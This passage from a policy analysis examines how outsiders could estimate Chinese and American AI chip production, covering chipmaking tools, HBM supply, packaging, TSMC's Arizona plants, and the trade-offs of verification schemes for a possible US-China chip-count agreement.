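The shift to Chinese-made tools is well under way for the rest of the equipment in a chip plant. Chinese-made tools were about 35% of those installed in Chinese plants in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). By value, they were only about 23% of the year's purchases (이 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*), presumably because the most expensive tools are still foreign. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, finds the clearest gains in tools that deposit, etch and clean layers or implant ions. YMTC, which makes flash memory, is aiming for 70% Chinese tools (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic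 chipmaking tools*).

Foreign toolmakers' sales figures are already harder to interpret. HK01's *韓國半導體設備商在華營收跌逾40% 中企設備自給率升破五成* reports that two South Korean toolmakers' revenue from China fell by 42% and 46% in 2025. An analyst quoted in the article attributes part of one company's decline to a gap in CXMT's spending and expects Chinese competitors to take more of its business over time. An outsider can't tell from the Korean accounts alone whether a Chinese plant has stopped expanding or has bought its tools from Chinese suppliers.

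Chinese toolmakers' published accounts fill part of this gap. Of the ten listed companies that have reported results for the first half of 2026, nine increased revenue by between 14% and 49% (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). An American analyst could add these companies' revenue to foreign toolmakers' sales to roughly estimate total spending on equipment. But the total wouldn't include Aishengna or show which plants got the tools.

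Tighter export controls could speed up the loss of foreign records. ASML's finance chief argues that the MATCH Act would push China to develop its own machines sooner. He is defending his company's sales, but the effect he describes is plausible. If a Chinese plant stopped buying from ASML, its new machines would no longer appear in ASML's sales records.

### Memory

Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 750,000 Ascend chips with HBM in 2026 use foreign HBM and the other 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The Chinese figure now looks too high. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume in late November 2026. CXMT expected only limited production of HBM3E, its most advanced type, by the end of the year. If none of the Chinese HBM arrived in time, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall from 1.5 million chips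 to about 1.26 million.

CXMT has also had delays with an earlier type, HBM3. The company had hoped to mass-produce it in the first half of 2026, but ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported in April that the schedule kept slipping.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for CXMT's HBM wafers, which Epoch AI also uses, rises steeply through 2028:

| Date | CXMT's wafers for HBM, per month |
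|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

CXMT probably has enough wafers for this. Tom's Hardware reports that it runs three plants that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and that planned expansion could take its total past 600,000. But CXMT has trouble making stacks that work. About 20–30% of its HBM3E is usable, against roughly 70% at SK Hynix, according to sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If CXMT's yield is 25%, an outsider who knew its exact wafer count but assumed SK Hynix's yield would overestimate its usable HBM output almost threefold.

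Every memory stack that CXMT makes could replace one that a Korean company would once have sold and recorded. Smuggled memory also leaves traces, such as the unexplained revenue that Epoch AI looks for in two distributors' accounts. As Chinese supply grows, Huawei will have less need to smuggle, and those traces will disappear too.

Huawei's own memory shows how little information analysts may have left as China becomes self-sufficient. The company says it designs its HBM but doesn't say who makes it. Tom's Hardware describes the memory on a card with the Ascend 950PR as HBM, while Epoch AI thinks that chip probably uses something slower. They may only disagree about what to call a proprietary design. Still, analysts can't settle who made this memory or what kind it is, whereas with foreign HBM they mostly argue about the number of stacks.

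CXMT's accounts could replace some of the lost information. The company listed in Shanghai in July 2026, so the rule that requires Cambricon to publish its production, sales and inventory should also apply to CXMT. But CXMT's annual report might not separate HBM from ordinary memory, and its prospectus listed no HBM project.

### Logic dies and packaging

TSMC could tell investigators how many logic dies it made for the Sophgo orders, but Huawei can use those dies only in older chips. They will soon run out, and then no foundry outside China will know anything about Ascend production.

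Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. The 2025 figure is well below Patel and colleagues' estimate for SMIC alone.

Lithography records offer a rough test of the plan. Processing 500,000 wafers a month, or 6 million a year, at 92 to 116 exposures each would keep 230 to 290 immersion machines busy around the clock. Older machines could print some of the coarser layers, but no plant runs its machines nonstop, and memory makers need many of China's 343 immersion machines, so China would probably have to get a lot more to reach 500,000. Washington could see the expansion coming if the new machines came from ASML, but it might miss machines from Aishengna.

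Even an accurate wafer count would reveal little about AI chip production. At a 39% die yield, 500,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 75 million Ascend 910Cs a year, far more than China could supply with memory, so most of the wafers would have to go to other products or to chips that use much more silicon.

Huawei's own plants make Chinese chip production even harder to track. SMIC at least publishes its total revenue, but a Huawei plant using SiCarrier tools could supply Huawei without any sale to an independent company.

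Packaging is different because Chinese firms already do it, so no foreign company has ever had a count of finished Ascends. Foreign toolmakers do have some evidence that Chinese packaging is expanding. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, reports its sales to China every quarter, and Epoch AI notes that China's share rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Export controls don't cover most of these bonding tools, so Western governments have few licence records for them. Tavenner finds that Chinese makers of assembly, test and packaging tools lost market share in 2025, so for now foreign sales records probably cover more of China's packaging equipment than they did a year earlier.

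### How large the error could become

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is close to Epoch's estimate for 2026 using all kinds of memory. Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million.

The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications, which Epoch AI guesses will do 16 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. If its 8-bit speed is half of that, as with the 950, one 980 would equal about four H100s, and the scenario would mean 3 to 4.5 million chips. If the 980 were half as fast as Epoch AI guesses but used the same amount of memory, the total would be 6 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Other estimates that Epoch AI cites put China's memory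 capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the original range to about 8–13 million. Epoch AI calls its figures a scenario rather than a forecast, and CXMT's delays are a good reason to treat them that way.

| | 2026 | 2028, Chinese HBM only | 2030, optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | About 1 million | 12–18 million |
| Size of a 50% error | 440,000 | About 500,000 | 6–9 million |

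An error of 6 to 9 million would be three to five times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. To keep the error at 440,000, outsiders would have to estimate Huawei's output to within about 2.4–3.7%. An agreement that fixed the ratio between the two countries would be no harder to check than it is now, but for one meant to prevent secret projects above a fixed size, the error would be 14 to 20 times as large.

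On balance, the percentage error seems more likely to grow than to shrink. It could shrink because outsiders would no longer have to estimate how much foreign memory Huawei had left, which is one of the shakiest steps in the present estimates. But more Chinese companies would be making memory and AI chips, and each would need its own estimate. Supply from foreign companies, the best-documented part of China's total, is also shrinking. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that foreign suppliers had 34% of China's AI server market in 2025 and that the research firm TrendForce expects 21% in 2026.

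### What TSMC and others are building in America

TSMC's first Arizona plant is increasing production of 4-nanometer chips. As of July 2026, TSMC planned to start moving equipment into a second plant in the fourth quarter and into a third in September 2027, and it was preparing the site for a fourth (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). President Trump is due to speak at the groundbreaking for a fifth phase on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion*, 2026). TSMC has pledged a total of $265 billion. The site could eventually have ten chip plants and two packaging plants (TechSpot, *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*), but TSMC hasn't given a construction timeline and says the pace will depend on demand.

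Arizona's share of AI chip output is probably small. In July 2026 TSMC made some of its first dies there for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, but still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). The plant also serves Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. In 2025 TSMC said that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometers and below. The latest pledge may raise that share, but TSMC's finance chief says that building a plant in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan (RecentlyHeard, *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand*, 2026).

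Other companies plan to do the later steps in the United States. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and then aimed to start production in early 2028. SK Hynix planned to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana later in 2028. Even if both kept to their schedules, few leading AI chips would go through every step from logic die to finished package in the United States before 2028.

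### Would American plants be easier to inspect?

Washington could legally admit Chinese inspectors to a plant in Phoenix without Taiwan's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since international inspectors already visit private American chemical plants under it. Trading access to plants in Arizona for access to SMIC's would also look more balanced than a trade involving an American plant that makes few AI chips.

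The packaging plants would matter more than the chip plants, because inspectors in Phoenix could count only wafers if TSMC still packaged the chips in Taiwan.

Partial onshoring would leave Beijing with a large error in its estimate of Nvidia's output. If half of Nvidia's chips went through American packaging plants with perfect inspection, and Beijing estimated the other half with a 15% error, its error on the total would be 7.5%. At Nvidia's 2026 output, that is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Huawei makes. TSMC could also move orders back to Taiwan if the inspections became inconvenient.

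American politics could also hinder inspections. Washington wants these plants partly to secure its supply of chips, and members of Congress who voted to subsidise them might object to having Chinese officials there. Inspectors from a third party would probably face less resistance.

Making chips in the United States would change Beijing's current sources fairly little. Nvidia would still publish its revenue, and TSMC would still report company-wide sales by process. Beijing would lose some trade data, because a chip that never left the United States wouldn't appear in Taiwan's export statistics. It would gain information from local permits for the new plants, though these can't replace a count of shipments.

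### Whether to agree early

The case for an early agreement is that much of China's equipment and memory can still be traced. Inspectors could check a Chinese declaration of lithography machines against ASML's records while those records still cover nearly every machine. They could also track CXMT's HBM from the beginning. The company is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, and monitors who arrived soon after it opened would have little past production to reconstruct. Monitors who arrived in 2030 might have to reconstruct years of output from several companies.

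Lithography records are less urgent than memory records because they will remain useful for longer. On Epoch AI's figures, the size of the error hardly changes before 2028. So 2027 and 2028 are probably the best time to establish a baseline, although an unexpected jump in Chinese production could end that period sooner.

Beijing may not want to bargain while it is weak. China has long refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and it could make the same argument about chips. World Journal reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, expects production capacity to be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips through 2028 and expects that constraint to ease considerably in about five years. If Chinese officials agree with him, they would have good reason to wait until the 2030s, because a quota based on 2026 output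 would hold China close to its weakest position.

Waiting looks less attractive to Beijing if Epoch AI is right about Nvidia. It expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Even an optimistic projection of Huawei's total for 2030 would be only 12–18% of that. China's share would have grown, but the absolute gap would have widened from about 22 million to more than 80 million. A cap on American production would therefore be very valuable to Beijing now, and Washington would be reluctant to offer one for the same reason.

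The argument about tracing inputs is a stronger reason to collect records early than to expect an early limit. Beijing could more easily accept a baseline count that didn't set a quota. The two governments could also deposit sealed production records each year and open them only if they later reached an agreement. China could put false figures in its records, but it would have to do so before it knew which figures would help it.

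Some of this work needs no agreement. ASML, Samsung and TSMC could preserve their records of past sales to China if their own governments asked. If Samsung followed the five-year rule for American exporters, then by the end of 2029, just before Chinese output might start to grow fastest, it could discard its records of the late-2024 rush to buy HBM.

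## Whether the two sides could accept the same accounting scheme

Each government would learn something about the other's supply chain even from a baseline count with no quota attached. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this side effect of monitoring is the main reason arms control is so rare. Their theory fits chips well, because Washington already uses export controls to hold back Chinese chip production, and a Chinese declaration would help it target those controls.

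### Coe and Vaynman's theory

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal and using what it had learned. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons, for example, also learns how to attack it. If the least monitoring that would deter cheating already reveals too much, no deal will work.

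In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the state that could arm keeps to a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded. S is the most the other side could offer for compliance, so it is also the most a cheating side could lose. G is how much better off the cheating side would be if it succeeded in arming than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

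Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least 11%. If satellites and spies provide only a 5% chance, inspectors have to make up the difference. But inspectors also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict, so that state will renege unless it gets a better deal. If raising the chance from 5% to 11% reveals too much, the two states can't agree on any level of inspection.

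Coe and Vaynman's model treats sanctions meant to constrain a rival's military as equivalent to war, so it can cover export controls with little adjustment. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three arms competitions that they say account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. In one of these, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq did so because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Because of Iraq's obstruction, inspectors could never reassure the world that its weapons programs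 were over, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited only battleships and other capital ships, which spies could reliably count. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and the Soviet refusal of Open Skies in 1955 fits this pattern. Chips are harder to monitor this way because satellites can't count wafers.

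Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics than this explanation does. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties only because neither state will accept monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. In her new book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that leadership changes or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

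NIPP (2026), a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control, blames weak enforcement, and says Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the process. This would matter a great deal in the model, which assumes the other side responds to any cheating it detects. If the cheating side in the example above expected a response only half the time, the chance of detection would have to be 33% instead of 11%.

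The model also assumes that monitors never accuse an honest state. Estimates of chip output can be too high as well as too low, so an agreement that punished every discrepancy would sometimes punish a state that had complied. To avoid this, the two governments would have to ignore small discrepancies, and then they would miss small violations.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Inspectors who only counted AI chips wouldn't have to tell military chips from civilian ones. But they would have to count chips that mostly serve ordinary businesses, which puts many more companies' secrets at risk.

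### What a Chinese declaration would give away

A detailed Chinese declaration would list finished chips by model, the plants that made the dies and memory, and any unused stock. Export-control officials at BIS could use the declaration as a list of targets. An exact figure for Huawei's leftover foreign memory, which outsiders can estimate only roughly, would help them judge when existing US controls would start to hurt most. Supplier names would show them which packaging firm or toolmaker they could blacklist next.

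Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China," according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But the Commerce Department had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. A Chinese official who had given Washington a list of suppliers that week would have had good reason to expect Washington to use it against China.

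A US declaration would give Beijing less new information, mainly how many in-house chips Google and Amazon have and how many AI chips are inside the United States. A list of American companies' suppliers would help Beijing target its own export controls on raw materials, but probably only slightly, because most of the important suppliers are already well known.

The objection is weaker for information that Washington already has. SemiAnalysis has published the names of two companies that it thinks supplied Huawei with restricted memory, and China would lose little by confirming their role. China would lose more by revealing which plants Huawei secretly controls, or which firms package its chips.

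### Ways to protect the declaration

Congress could bar the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, from seeing Chinese declarations. US law already forbids the Census Bureau to pass a person's or company's answers to tax or immigration officials. But Congress could later repeal the ban on BIS, and Beijing would have trouble telling whether anyone had broken it, because BIS could claim to have found a supplier by other means.

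The Treasury leads the US side in AI talks with China, while the Commerce Department runs the export controls. This separation wouldn't reassure Beijing much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent plays down his differences with the Commerce secretary over chips and says the administration will make sure "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

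China could instead report only a total. That would hide the suppliers' names, but Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can allow unintended inferences. Suppose China declared 900,000 Ascends with HBM for 2026, while Epoch AI estimates 750,000. If the extra 150,000 were all 910Cs, they would have needed about 1.5 million more HBM stacks. CXMT was not yet making HBM in volume, so US officials would start looking for an unknown foreign supplier.

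A single total for all types of chip would prevent that inference, because the extra chips might be 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM. But then inspectors couldn't check the total against the supply of HBM either. They would have to rely on counts at the packaging plants, so a country that wanted to declare less detail would have to give inspectors more access.

Washington could also offer to relax export controls in exchange for disclosure. Access to Nvidia's H200 would probably be a weak incentive, since Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be a stronger one, because Chinese trade negotiators have asked for it. A million stacks of newer HBM a year would be enough for about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 11% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 but less than 0.5% of Nvidia's. The sales would also leave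 records in South Korea, which would make part of Huawei's output easier to count.

This trade is better than the other two replies, but it would be hard to get Washington to accept it while the administration is tightening controls. Beijing would worry that the US could stop selling memory at any time after China had disclosed information it could never take back. Beijing would probably want to release its records in stages, with a delivery of memory after each one.

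### Four meanings of balance

Officials who ask for a balanced scheme could mean at least four things. One is the same procedures for both states, as when the US and the Soviet Union could each keep 30 inspectors at the other's missile plant. Another is equal new information, where each state learns about as much that it didn't already know. A third is equal confidence, where each is about as sure as the other that it would notice cheating. A fourth is equal risk, where each would lose about as much if the other misused what it learned.

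A scheme can't give both sides equal confidence and equal new information, because Washington starts with a less accurate percentage estimate of Chinese output than Beijing has of American output. Washington would have to learn more to become equally confident. If that requires more intrusive access, the procedures will differ, and China will probably take the larger risk.

Whether an exchange gives both sides equal new information depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an exchange cut Beijing's error on Nvidia's output from 15% to 5%, and Washington's error on Huawei's from 50% to 5%. Washington's error would shrink by a factor of ten and Beijing's by a factor of three. In H100-equivalents, however, Beijing's error would fall by 2.3 million and Washington's by about 400,000. Negotiators on either side could use these figures to argue that the other had gained more.

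Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was talking about relations in general and didn't define either word. Diplomats often settle for the same procedures for both sides, probably because that kind of balance is the easiest to write down and defend at home.

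### Comparing five schemes

| Scheme | Same procedures | Equal new information | Equal confidence | Equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations alone | Yes | No: Washington gets more news, if it believes it | No: Beijing can check more | No: China risks more |
| Equal factory monitoring | Yes, on paper | Only if Taiwan takes part | Only if Taiwan takes part | No: China risks more |
| Unequal access in exchange for concessions | No | No | Possible | No, but China is paid for the difference |
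| A third party holds the data | Yes | Roughly: each learns little | Yes, if both trust the third party | Roughly, unless the data leak |
| Loose limits | Yes | Neither needs much | Closer, for a few years | Lower for both |

Declarations alone would be quick and inexpensive. But the United States would have little to check the Chinese figures against, so a false one might go undetected for years. Declarations would still give later inspectors figures to test.

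Even if both countries allowed equal monitoring of their factories, Chinese inspectors in America would see little as long as TSMC packages Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Soviet inspectors in Utah saw similarly little.

Trading unequal access for other concessions would be the most direct way to give each government what it lacks. Washington might get monitors at Huawei's packaging plants, while Beijing got memory chips or a cap on American production. Moscow accepted unequal access in 1987 but refused it in the New START talks, when it didn't want what Washington offered in return. Beijing would have an extra reason to refuse, because its leaders would find it hard to defend anything that resembled the "unequal treaties", as China calls the agreements that foreign powers forced on it in the nineteenth century.

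Under a third-party scheme, each government would give its full records to an inspectorate, which would check them at the packaging plants. The inspectorate would tell the other government only whether the total was within the limit. Suppliers' names would stay secret, and neither side would have to trust records written by the other. But both would have to trust the inspectorate's staff, and the American eavesdropping in Iraq shows that a powerful member can exploit an international body.

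If a third party found a violation, the accused government would demand the evidence, and publishing it could expose the suppliers that the scheme was meant to protect. Coe and Vaynman cite research on a similar dilemma, in which revealing proof of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect or weaken other states' reasons to comply.

Small errors in counting chips would be harmless if production limits were loose. Suppose each country's limit were twice Epoch AI's estimate of its 2026 output. Nvidia could then make up to 46 million H100-equivalents and Huawei up to 1.76 million. Huawei's true output could be almost double the estimate without exceeding its limit. If both companies grew as Epoch AI projects, Nvidia would reach its limit in about 2027 and Huawei probably not before 2029. Beijing would therefore soon need a good count of Nvidia's chips, which are easier to count than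 Huawei's. Washington would have more time to get a good count of Huawei's.

The drawback for Washington is that the agreement would restrain American companies about two years before it restrained Huawei. Washington would also need an accurate count of Chinese chips just as China's supply chain was becoming harder to follow. Loose limits would therefore allow time to build an inspection system but couldn't replace one.

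A third-party inspectorate with loose limits looks like the easiest of these schemes for both governments to accept. Unequal access might give Washington better assurance, but Beijing would probably demand large concessions in return.

### How much unequal visibility matters

Unequal visibility is arguably a minor obstacle. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as outsiders think, Nvidia would still be far ahead. If both governments wanted an agreement, they could also help prove their own counts. China could share purchase records and electricity bills, and let visitors see the installed chips. Coe and Vaynman likewise say arming isn't inherently hard to observe, since a state can always grant access. In the worked example above, an 11% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating.

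The opposing argument is that neither government would trust the other's records. A state that wanted to hide 100,000 chips could fake matching invoices and electricity bills, and any help it offered would be part of the deception. Huawei's small output is also a poor guide to a future in which China makes much more of its own memory. Even a small share of hidden chips could support a secret AI project.

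Distrust of records is a good reason to reject a scheme that relies on paperwork, but random checks of serial numbers and counts at the packaging plants can address much of that distrust. Whether China would allow them depends largely on what it expects Washington to do with the information.

Unequal visibility seems manageable for a loose limit in the next two years, because Huawei is so far behind. It would prevent deep cuts unless China accepted much more inspection than either government has discussed in public.

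### What Chinese officials and commentators have said

Chinese statements around this autumn's talks have focused on AI risks and incidents rather than counting chips. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times. He was not reported to have proposed a way to verify either goal.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, comes closest to discussing verification. It spoke to people involved in the Chinese side of the talks, and suggests that the two countries agree on which AI incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and how to respond when a country fails to report. Responding to such a failure would require some way to discover unreported incidents, but the commentary doesn't propose one.

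In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. The checks would then apply to AI companies, not chip plants.

China's record on nuclear and chemical weapons gives some idea of how it might respond to a chip count. Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that a small nuclear force is safer if rivals don't know exactly how many weapons it has or where they are. The same reasoning would favour keeping Huawei's suppliers secret. But China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to every member. Yuyuan Tantian similarly wants more countries to take part in discussions of AI. This suggests Beijing would prefer international inspectors to American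 ones.

### The AI dialogue announced in September

The new US-China dialogue on AI would be the obvious place to raise a chip count. The two governments held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the other. Because the dialogue grew out of trade talks, negotiators could in principle exchange disclosure for relaxed export controls in the same talks.

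After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November 2026". The Taiwanese outlet UDN later reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November. As of 3 December, there was no confirmation of whether that session had taken place.

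Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought at least some minimal limits would be good, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. Five days later, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due in November, so it evidently didn't count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange.

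The most concrete result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

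The agenda that Bessent described in November covered methods for testing advanced models, human control and alerts about serious incidents, but not chip accounting. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire, who was sceptical about SMIC's output, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

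The incident channel could still give the two governments some relevant practice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well they protect sensitive information. A chip count would need the same things, and Huawei's list of suppliers is probably more sensitive than most incident reports.
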